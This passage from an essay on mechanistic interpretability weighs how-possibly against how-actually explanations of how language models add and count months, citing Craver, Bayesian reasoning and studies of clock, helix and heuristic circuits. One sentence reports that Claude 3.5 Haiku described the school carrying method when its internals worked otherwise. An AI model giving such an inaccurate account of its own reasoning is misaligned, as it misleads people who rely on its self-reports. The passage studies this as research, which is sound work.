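The epistemic reading has its own weakness. Verreault-Julien (2023) points out in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* that people who know less can rule out less, so more explanations are epistemically possible for them. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. A haematologist suggested that the cause might be the vector (the modified virus that carries the vaccine's genetic material), an additive or something in the production process. Later evidence pointed to the vector. A layperson could have ruled out fewer causes, and so would have had a longer list of epistemically possible explanations, but it would be strange if that made the layperson's list more valuable.

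The later version in Knuuttila and colleagues' volume explains why such lists can still be worth having. Researchers choose an explanation by comparing candidates, and they cannot choose the right one if nobody has thought of it. The quality of a candidate also depends on where it came from. One haematologist might suspect the vaccine because of a statistical model, and another because a chatbot suggested it. Neither can rule the vaccine out, but one may have better reason than the other to take it seriously.

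Verreault-Julien suggests three ways a candidate can have value even if it comes from a neural network that nobody fully understands. Researchers may know enough about what the network does, they may be able to establish a different kind of possibility, or the candidate may be promising enough to investigate. An example of the first is a network that predicted how quickly an observer would spot objects of different colours in a forest. Its predictions suggested that tigers are orange because the colour hides them from their prey, since most mammals cannot distinguish orange from green. The researchers checked the predictions for 25 colours with human volunteers, using images altered to imitate the animals' vision. This gave them some assurance that the network had picked up what really makes a colour hard to see.

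Rotation and a memorized table both meet these standards. Nanda's team worked out most of what the small network does, training has shown that rotation is causally possible in the small setting, and researchers know what to look for in a language model. The same network memorized its training sums before it learned to rotate, so training can produce tables too, and researchers can also test for them. The small networks therefore make rotation a serious candidate but give no reason to favor it over a table.

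### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts agree that the clock algorithm, if correct, provides a how-actually explanation of the small network's sums. They also agree that the small networks alone do not provide a how-actually explanation of a language model's answer.

For Reutlinger and colleagues, the explanans in a how-possibly explanation of the answer "February" only has to refer to possible factors. They do not specify what kind of possibility they mean, so the modular addition network easily qualifies. But on Verreault-Julien's account, the verdict depends on which possibility is claimed. The network supports the claim that some weights would make a language model rotate, but it does not establish that training on text could produce them. Someone who hears that rotation is a how-possibly explanation of "February" might well take it to mean the second claim, for which the small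 network provides only weak evidence.

The accounts also direct attention to different gaps. Reutlinger and colleagues ask whether the explanans is true and, for autonomous models, how scientists could justify the idealizations without a framework theory. If a language model contains a circle of months but doesn't use it, the statement that the model represents months as angles would still be true. Reutlinger and colleagues could still reject it as a how-actually explanation, because they treat truth as necessary but not sufficient. But the fault would not be clear from their veridicality condition. Under Verreault-Julien's conditions, the fault is in the claim that the model behaves as it does "because" it represents months as angles.

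The two accounts also differ on understanding. For Reutlinger and colleagues, grasping the model is enough for how-possibly understanding. Verreault-Julien leaves open whether claims of possible explanation are themselves explanations, and says that more work is needed to show how knowledge of possibilities contributes to understanding. On Reutlinger and colleagues' account, then, a student who can work through 8 + 6 on a clock face has how-possibly understanding of the language model. On Verreault-Julien's account, the student knows that a certain mechanism is possible, but it is still an open question how this helps them understand the language model.

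Verreault-Julien would disagree most sharply with Reutlinger and colleagues if researchers showed that training on text can never produce rotation. By Verreault-Julien's standard, it would be false that a language model could have learned from text to answer "February" by rotation, and anyone who had offered this as a how-possibly explanation would have been wrong. Reutlinger and colleagues could still say that the small network provides a how-possibly explanation, because some weights would make a language model answer by rotation, even though training on text would never produce them.

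## What evidence would show that a language model uses the mechanism

On both accounts, only evidence from inside the language model could show that it answers "February" by rotation. Neither sets out what evidence would be required. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver offers a checklist for mechanisms in general, based on the study of nerve cells.

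### From possible to actual mechanisms

People can multiply by sliding two sticks with logarithmic scales past each other, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. This method gives the right answers, but most people don't multiply this way. Craver uses this example to show that a model can reproduce what a system does without explaining how the system does it.

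Craver places models that aim to explain on a scale. How-possibly models, at one end, are loosely constrained conjectures whose parts may not exist. How-plausibly models, in the middle, fit what researchers already know about the parts and their organization. How-actually models are at the other end. The scale measures how well the evidence supports a conjecture of the form "p because q", so Verreault-Julien would call even a conjecture at the how-possibly end a weakly supported how-actually claim.

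Craver's main case is the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. Its term for the flow of sodium through the cell membrane contains the factor m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively pictured three particles, each with probability m of being in place, and a fourth with probability h of not blocking the way. The equation predicted the pulse very well, but they denied that this was evidence for the particles, since equations of a quite different form could have fitted the data equally well. Craver holds that nobody could explain the pulse until biologists later isolated the proteins that let sodium through and worked out how they open and close.

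Craver's checklist covers four things.

- **The phenomenon.** Researchers need to know how the system behaves under unusual conditions as well as normal ones, because two mechanisms may agree on the normal cases and differ elsewhere.
- **The parts.** Real parts show up under several independent methods and exist in ordinary conditions, and researchers can use them to change other things.
- **The activities.** If one part acts on another, changing the first should change the second.
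- **The organization.** The arrangement and timing of the parts should account for the behaviour of the whole.

Craver also warns that "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide a gap in an explanation. For example, "The model encodes the months on a circle and processes them to get February" uses the word "processes" where it should describe the rotation.

A mechanism's parts are harder to identify in a language model than in a nerve cell. Williams and colleagues note that neurons, attention heads and other obvious components often do not match functional roles. A part may instead be a direction spread over thousands of neurons, and finding that direction is a large part of showing that the model uses the mechanism.

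No philosopher appears to have applied the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanation directly to interpretability research. In the nearest work, which is more general, Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophical literature on mechanisms to interpretability researchers, and Rabiza describes how to explain deep learning systems by breaking them into functional components and putting these back together. Applying Craver's scale to the month question therefore goes further than this work does.

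### Link uncertainty and its critics

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, can decrease as researchers gather evidence. For Schelling's checkerboard model, studies in the 1990s provided limited evidence that personal preferences cause segregation in real cities.

Sullivan compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One recognizes skin cancer in photographs, and doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but it partly picks up doctors' decisions to order tests. A third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its designers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although many of the features it uses reflect grooming and pose. The three differ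 greatly in how much they help anyone understand, and Sullivan attributes this to how well each model is linked to the phenomenon, rather than to its opacity.

Some philosophers agree that the link matters but think opacity is a problem too. Sullivan argues that a climate scientist can use a subroutine for factorials without knowing how it works. The critics reply that anyone can check that subroutine against the short definition of a factorial, but nobody has such a definition for what a large trained network computes. In their view, explaining a phenomenon with a network also requires understanding the network better.

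Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much such networks explain. On Jensen's account, the networks show that one piece of information depends on another, but not which causal mechanisms underlie the dependence. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and classifies the networks as phenomenological models, which is also how Craver classifies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

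This debate concerns networks that scientists use to study something else, such as diseases. In the month question, the target is itself a network, the language model. The small network is the model in Sullivan's sense. Researchers understand it unusually well, so its opacity is less of an obstacle than the missing link between it and the language model. They can look for that link inside the language model. Jensen's term remains useful for a partial result. If researchers found that a circle of months affects the answer, but not how the language model combines the month with the number, they would have part of the link and would still be uncertain about the mechanism.

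### How much a finding should count

The weight of a finding depends on how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Let H be the hypothesis that the language model rotates, R the rival hypothesis that it uses a memorized table, and E a finding. If H and R are the only candidates, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | R) P(R)]

P(H) is the probability of rotation before the finding, and P(E | H) is the probability of the finding if the model does rotate.

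Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives rotation a probability of 0.3 and the table 0.7, then finds a circle of months in the activations. The probability of finding a circle is 0.9 if the model rotates and 0.8 if it uses a table, since word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle. The probability of rotation is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33, so the researcher has learned very little from the circle about which mechanism the model uses.

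Now suppose the researcher finds something with a probability of only 0.1 under the table hypothesis. The probability of rotation is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. Rotation predicts both findings equally well, so the results differ only because the table hypothesis gives the two findings different probabilities.

Weak findings add up slowly. Ten independent findings of the first sort would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.58, which is still less than a single finding of the second sort would raise it. Finding the same circle in ten layers would not count as ten independent findings, because later layers partly copy earlier ones.

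### Matching answers and readable months

If a language model gets all 144 combinations of month and number right, the probability that it uses rotation stays at 0.3, because a lookup table or counting forward would give the same answers.

Mistakes are more informative. A model that counts forward one month at a time might fail more often with larger numbers, and one that uses a table might fail on pairs that are rare in text. A model that rotates imprecisely should produce near misses. With the two circles described earlier, of 30 and 150 degrees a step, these would tend to be two months off, because those months score highest after the correct one. But each pattern could have other causes, and a model that makes few mistakes provides little of this evidence.

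The next kind of evidence is that researchers can read the months off the activations. They usually do this by training a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts some property from the activations, such as the sine and cosine of the starting month. But what a probe finds may play no part in the answer, like the letters in Millière and Buckner's pond. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision. Researchers can use signals from many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will classify it. Language models likewise hold grammatical information that their task does not require.

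Months pose another problem because there are only twelve. If each month has one list of thousands of activations, a linear formula can almost always place the months on a circle in any order, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a circle. Researchers have to check that the formula also works for months they left out when fitting it, or that the circle is visible without any fitting, as the few large waves were in the embeddings of the small modular addition network.

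### Changing the representation

Activation patching tests whether the model depends on a representation that researchers have found in it. But replacing its entire representation of one month with that of another would not distinguish rotation from a lookup table, because both need the starting month as input.

A sharper test changes only the two coordinates that give a month's position on the circle. If researchers move August forward by 90 degrees, rotation predicts that the answer for six months later changes from February to May, and that the answer shifts by three months whatever number of months is added. If they move August forward by only 15 degrees, halfway to September, rotation predicts equal logits for February and March as the answer for six months later. A lookup table has no entry for that halfway point, but a network that blends the nearest entries could give the same result.

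*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says researchers should use interventions to establish whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific. The circle would be necessary if the model's answers failed without it, sufficient if the model could still answer when researchers removed other information about the month, and specific if removing the circle left unrelated abilities, such as naming capitals, intact.

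Interventions can understate or overstate a part's importance. When researchers disable attention heads, later components may partly make up for the loss, so a part that matters can look dispensable. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite error in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, although birds that lose it permanently soon recover. The sudden change also disturbs other regions, which makes the silenced one look more important than it is. The results of patching also depend on how researchers alter the prompt and measure the effect.

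### Finding the steps that combine the parts

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters, showing what it does, and showing how the components work together. For rotation, researchers would need to find where the model combines the angles of the month and the number into the angle of the answer.

If the model uses the clock algorithm, its activations after that point should contain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, whatever the two original angles were. Six months after August, nine months after May and two months after December are all February, so all three prompts should lead to the same position on the circle after that point and to different positions before it.

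Researchers can test the connection by combining two interventions. They change the month's angle early in the calculation, then restore the original summed angle later. If the answer returns to February, the month affects the answer only through the summed angle. If the answer is still wrong, the month also affects it in another way. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice preparing a movement. Activity in a motor area recovered after researchers briefly silenced one side, but not after they silenced both. Both experiments were needed to show that each side can restore the other.

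Agreement between steps is evidence in its own right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define the *co-explanation* of an explanation E for two observations as

log [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) P(x₂ | E))]

Co-explanation is positive when the explanation makes the observations more likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose the months could lie on a circle with any of five equally likely frequencies, and the logits could follow a wave with any of the same five. Rotation requires the two frequencies to match but does not predict which one occurs. The probability of finding frequency 1 in both places is 1/5 under rotation and 1/25 if the two are unrelated, so the co-explanation is log 5.

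With months, however, the two are probably related even without rotation, because frequency 1 is just calendar order, which word statistics could produce at both ends of the network. A match at frequency 5, where each month is 150 degrees from the next, would be much harder to explain that way.

### Excluding rivals

So far the rival has been a table, but there are others, such as the pizza algorithm. Suppose a researcher gives the clock algorithm a probability of 0.3, a table 0.5 and the pizza algorithm 0.2, then finds that moving a month around the circle moves the answer as predicted. If that result has a probability of 0.9 under either circular algorithm and 0.02 under the table, the probabilities become 0.59 for the clock, 0.39 for the pizza and 0.02 for the table. The result nearly eliminates the table but doesn't change the ratio between the clock and the pizza.

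To separate those two, researchers would need a test like the one Zhong's team used, which measures whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Without such a test, there is good evidence in this example that the model uses a circle to add, but not that it uses the clock algorithm specifically.

There may also be mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and Bayes' theorem can't be used to find them. Nanda's team described the clock algorithm before anyone had described the pizza algorithm. At that time, evidence that the numbers lay on circles would have seemed to favour the clock more strongly than it actually did.

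When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing other virtues, such as simplicity and being *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it fit worse or makes it more complicated. A table is easy to vary, since one can change a single entry to fit any surprising answer, whereas rotation determines all 144 answers together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs of truth. Whether they are in a trained network is partly an empirical question, because training may not produce the mechanism that describes the answers most simply. The small modular addition network, for example, held a table of its training sums for thousands of passes before the circles replaced it.

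### Coverage and new errors

A real mechanism may account for only some of a model's answers. Suppose a model gets 130 of the 144 combinations right, and the rotation circuit on its own gets 90 of those right. The other 40 need a different explanation, or an additional one. "Six months after August" could be among the 90 or the 40, so an average over all prompts does not show how the model arrived at "February". The circuit should also still work when the question is worded differently, such as "half a year after August".

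The most demanding test is to predict errors that nobody has observed yet. Suppose researchers find that the model places September too far round a single circle, by 20 degrees. Months are 30 degrees apart, so the model's answers should be one month late when the question starts from September and correct when it starts from August. If the model used a table instead, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

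Craver's example of this is a tiny movement of electric charge when a sodium channel opens. The movement seems to do nothing for the nerve cell, but a charged part of the channel has to move for the channel to open, so any correct account of the channel has to include the movement. A misplaced September would also be useless to the model, and for that reason it would be good evidence about the mechanism.

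Few current methods come close to this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict, and finds that none meets all three criteria. It rates probing as reproducible but gives it only a "maybe" on the other two.

### When many circuits pass the same test

All these tests assume that the evidence can eventually single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example was a network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

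"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" applies two strategies that interpretability researchers use to a small network. The first looks for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour and then interprets their parts. It found 85 circuits that made no errors, with 45,543 interpretations in all, or about 536 per circuit. The second starts from possible algorithms and looks for places in the network that match their steps, checking the match by intervention. It found 159 successful mappings. These numbers grew rapidly with the size of the network.

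One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If everything above 0.25 counts as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". If the threshold is 0.75, it computes "A and B". Both descriptions are accurate, but both leave out that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1.

Many circuits can also pass without contradicting one another. For example, a modular addition network might use five circles when any three would be enough for perfect accuracy. Ten different three-circle circuits would then each be sufficient to reproduce the network's answers. A contradiction arises only if someone calls one of them *the* mechanism, because the network uses all five circles.

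The result is more damaging where the explanations exclude each other. If two algorithms with different intermediate steps both pass every intervention, the results are equally probable under each and cannot favour either. Each explanation is then a how-possibly explanation, even though the evidence for it comes from inside the network it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who gave apparently valid but inconsistent accounts of the same model. Such conflicts do not always last. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes a dispute in which a third study found that both sides were partly right and had used methods that made their results incomparable.

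Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it leaves open how the model actually produces its answer. Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The 85 circuits passed a test of behaviour, which is also the weakest kind of evidence for rotation. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests as well.

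*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that circuits with different components carry out the same function. If this holds generally, researchers could disagree about which attention heads are involved and still agree that the model rotates. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, so researchers need to test in each case whether different circuits carry out the same function.

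The problem may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Prompts that the model confidently answers with "February" would therefore be better to study than prompts where it gives the same answer with less confidence.

If a language model has two circuits for the month question and both rotate, it is still true that the model rotates. But if one rotates and the other uses a lookup table, the how-actually explanation has to include whichever of them contributed on that occasion.

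### Grading the small networks

The website Mechanistic Validity provides a framework for grading claims that a component carries out a particular computation in a particular model. The site names no authors, so its verdicts are only as good as the reasons given for them. The framework separates five questions: whether the claimed mechanism is a clear and testable idea, whether the evidence shows that it causes the behaviour, how far the result extends, whether the measurements are reliable, and whether the interpretation fits the evidence. Strong evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on another.

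Mechanistic Validity's highest grade, out of five, is "Validated (within scope)". According to its *Verdict Tier 5*, a claim receives this grade only if researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new quantitative prediction and have tested where the mechanism stops working. Both small-network results receive it, modular addition for a one-layer transformer with a single task and superposition for toy models whose features researchers already know.

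Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives modular addition too generous a verdict. It says the clock algorithm explains every parameter and leaves no variation unexplained. But the formula that Nanda's team fitted to the logits left some variation unexplained, and their account of the middle of the calculation was incomplete. Under the framework's rules, an unexplained component within the claimed scope should lower the grade by one step.

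The case study also treats each frequency as if it were used for its own set of sums, but in the clock algorithm every circle contributes to every sum. It rules out alternatives on the ground that only the clock algorithm could explain the waves in the weights. But pizza networks also have circular embeddings, and Prieto's team found a circle of months in a network that did no arithmetic. The removal and substitution tests still make the clock algorithm the best-supported explanation of the answers given by the case study's network.

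The same case study identifies a "critical gap" outside the small network and describes it as unknown whether larger models represent numbers this way, although researchers published tests of language models in 2024 and 2025. The framework's study of a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, rates the causal evidence as only "causally suggestive", although few circuits in language models have been studied more closely. That circuit has 26 attention heads, which pick out the right name to complete a sentence. The site's index of case studies lists features found by sparse autoencoders only as "Proposed".

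In this framework, a grade given to a claim about a small network does not carry over to a large one. A claim with a wider scope is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

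## Whether language models add the way the small networks do

In 2024, researchers began looking inside pretrained language models for the circles found in the small networks. They found months arranged in circles, and wave patterns in how the models represent ordinary numbers. Researchers took longer to work out what the models do with these structures, and the best evidence on the August question dates from May 2026.

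### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Mistral 7B (about 7 billion) for features that need more than one dimension. They used dictionary learning to break the activations into many learned directions, then grouped similar directions. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles representing the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral also had circles of days and months, with "winter" between December and January on the month circle.

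A model can have such a circle and still be unable to add with it. Engels and colleagues tested all 144 combinations of month and number with prompts such as "Four months from January is". GPT-2 got 10 right, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing, while Mistral 7B got 125 and Llama 3 8B got 143. Both larger models gave the correct month for six months after August.

To test whether these two models use their circles, the researchers changed the activation at the word for the starting month. They moved its point on the circle to the position of another month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the logits almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other month. The point's two coordinates therefore carried most of the information about the starting month that the later layers used.

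Like any result from swapping the starting month, this is as consistent with a lookup table as with a rotation. Engels and colleagues traced the later steps less fully. MLPs at the last position compute the answer. In Mistral, after the researchers subtracted everything the two inputs explained separately, the resulting weekday lay on a clear circle at layer 25. They suggested that the late MLPs might use the clock or pizza algorithm, but did not test this.

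Mistral's mistakes do not settle the question either. Of its 19 wrong answers, 17 were one month early, such as "June" for six months after January. A slightly inaccurate rotation could produce a neighbouring month, but a model that counted January as the first of the six months would also answer "June".

### Waves in ordinary numbers

Sums such as 15 + 93 do not wrap around, so a network cannot solve them with modular addition alone. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solves such sums. They trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 percent of new sums right, and then broke each layer's contribution to the logits into waves. Some waves were very long, and the strongest of the short ones repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10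 numbers.

For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 10 can favour every number that ends in 8. This is addition modulo 10, which small networks could do with a clock. A wave with a long period favours numbers near 108, but it is too flat to separate 108 from 107. Together the two waves single out 108, because the nearest other numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out either the long or the short waves. The model's accuracy, in percent, was then:

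| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

So the MLPs mainly supplied the rough size of the answer, and attention contributed more to its exact value. The errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

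The short waves came from learning to predict text. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on the sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves and reached 94.4 percent accuracy. GPT-2 Small, trained the same way, reached only 54 percent, but it reached 100 percent when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model. The small modular addition networks, by contrast, learned their waves from sums.

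Because of the fine-tuning, these experiments do not show how an ordinary language model adds. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two models that had not been fine-tuned, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), after putting four worked examples in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, whose internals were not public, they could examine only the wrong answers. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10. A model that relied on a wave of period 10 would make such errors, but so would one that sometimes failed to carry.

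#### Peaks without arithmetic

Later work showed that waves alone are weak evidence that a language model adds the way the small networks do. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined. The systems included large language models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and older sets of word embeddings, GloVe and FastText, that do no arithmetic. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text has the same peaks.

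Fu and colleagues also proved that a peak at period 10 is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear read-out to recover a number's last digit. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the peak depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are. If the numbers within each group differ much more than the averages do, the groups overlap and no linear read-out can separate them.

Researchers compared models with around 300 million parameters, trained on the same text. They could read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings with a score of 85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at period 10, but its score was no better than chance. The researchers then trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The peaks remained,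 but the score fell to chance.

Many language models pass this stricter test. In models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This extends the evidence about what models represent, but not about how they add, to very large models. Fu and colleagues list Nanda's and Zhou's teams among researchers who inferred modular structure from peaks, but the criticism applies less to those two teams because both also removed the waves and measured how much performance fell.

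### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed that language models use the clock algorithm itself. They tested three models, without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent.

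They began with how GPT-J represents a single number. Its activations contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay roughly in a line. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and combined all of this in one formula:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the activation for the number a. The brackets hold nine terms, one for the line and two for each period, and the matrix C maps them to the model's activations. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix.

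#### Patching against the baselines

To find out whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, such as 20 + 5 in place of 63 + 5. They then replaced the activation at the first number with the value that the formula gives for 63, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer, 68, rose. For comparison, they did the same with the actual activation and with three other approximations. One of these kept only the activation's nine principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. At the best layer of GPT-J, the average rises were:

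| Replacement | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86 percent of the full effect. The circles on their own recovered 82 percent, so the line adds little.

Because a formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix with the numbers in a random order. Patching with this shuffled helix had no meaningful effect. When they fitted the original helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 percent, it still did better than the principal components. Erasing the helix from the activations hurt the model about as much as erasing the whole activation.

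The helix captures only part of how these models represent numbers. It did worse than the principal components when the models had to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve an equation such as x − 7 = 0.

#### From two helices to one

In GPT-J, the researchers traced the addition through four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position.
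3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the third stage is that a helix for a + b, with only nine terms, could replace the activations at the last position, and at some layers it worked better than 27 principal components. Individual neurons fit the account too. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to solve 80 percent of the sums, and their inputs rose and fell with a, b and a + b at the same four periods. With those inputs replaced by fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of the accuracy that the actual values gave.

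Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation. Nanda's team left the same gap in their account of the small network. The gap matters more for GPT-J because the pizza algorithm also starts and ends with circles, and the paper does not rule it out. The claim that GPT-J turns two helices into a third is well supported, but the claim that it does so with the clock algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm is still a hypothesis.

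GPT-J's mistakes also support the helix. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were exactly 10 too low and 28 percent were 10 too high. A wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10 gives the same score to two numbers that are ten apart, so only the wave of period 100 can separate them. If all four waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer ten away 3.81, and an answer one away 1.12.

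Forgetting to carry would also make an answer too low by 10, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among the others. This is evidence that forgotten carries don't explain the errors, and GPT-4's errors alone could not have provided it.

The case is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix worked well for the separate numbers, but the helix for a + b accounted for less of the activity at the last position than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLPs are *gated*, meaning each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

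### Many rules or one algorithm

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models (8B and 70B). They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics", or many simple rules, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

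"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's performance. Within it, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and late layer were enough for high performance. The paper then plotted when each neuron was active. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to the range that one of the numbers fell in, or to its remainder after division. Each neuron raised the logit of 158 a little, and together they made it the highest.

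The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. The match was approximate, because they counted a neuron as following a rule if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule picked out.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size the company has not published. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

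#### Where the accounts overlap

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. If a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 8, it is true both that it follows a rule about last digits and that its activation is a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 8. Similarly, the activation of a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be one crest of a long wave. Claude's two paths resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2 XL. McCracken's team had already described the small networks as combining many loose sets of possible answers.

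But the accounts differ on whether the model needs to represent the sum before it produces an answer, and experiments can test this. In the clock algorithm, some layers produce a representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this step, because each neuron could respond to the two numbers directly and raise the logits of suitable answers. Researchers can replace the suspected sum partway through the model and check whether the answer changes to match. In GPT-J, it did when they patched in the helix for a + b. For Llama, where the helix fitted less well, better evidence came from a study of calendar months.

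### How Llama gets from August to February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on plain sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The study found that the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and only then converts 14 to "February". It does not rotate August by half a turn, although its circular representations of months and weekdays would suggest that method.

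The model's mistakes already suggested this. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. But with offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, and right only 55 percent of the time when they added up to more. For offsets of up to 12 months, its overall accuracy was 82 percent.

#### Finding the step

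To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions that can be copied from one prompt into another to change the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position, swapping the month this way worked 93 percent of the time, and swapping the number of months worked 98 percent of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the month mostly stopped working, but swapping the result now worked 85 percent of the time. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18. Hours, weekdays and plain sums showed much the same pattern.

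They then looked for a circle of months at that point but found none. The circle was present at the word "August" in both earlier and later layers. At the last position, where the calculation takes place, a circle for the resulting month appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

#### Patching between months and sums

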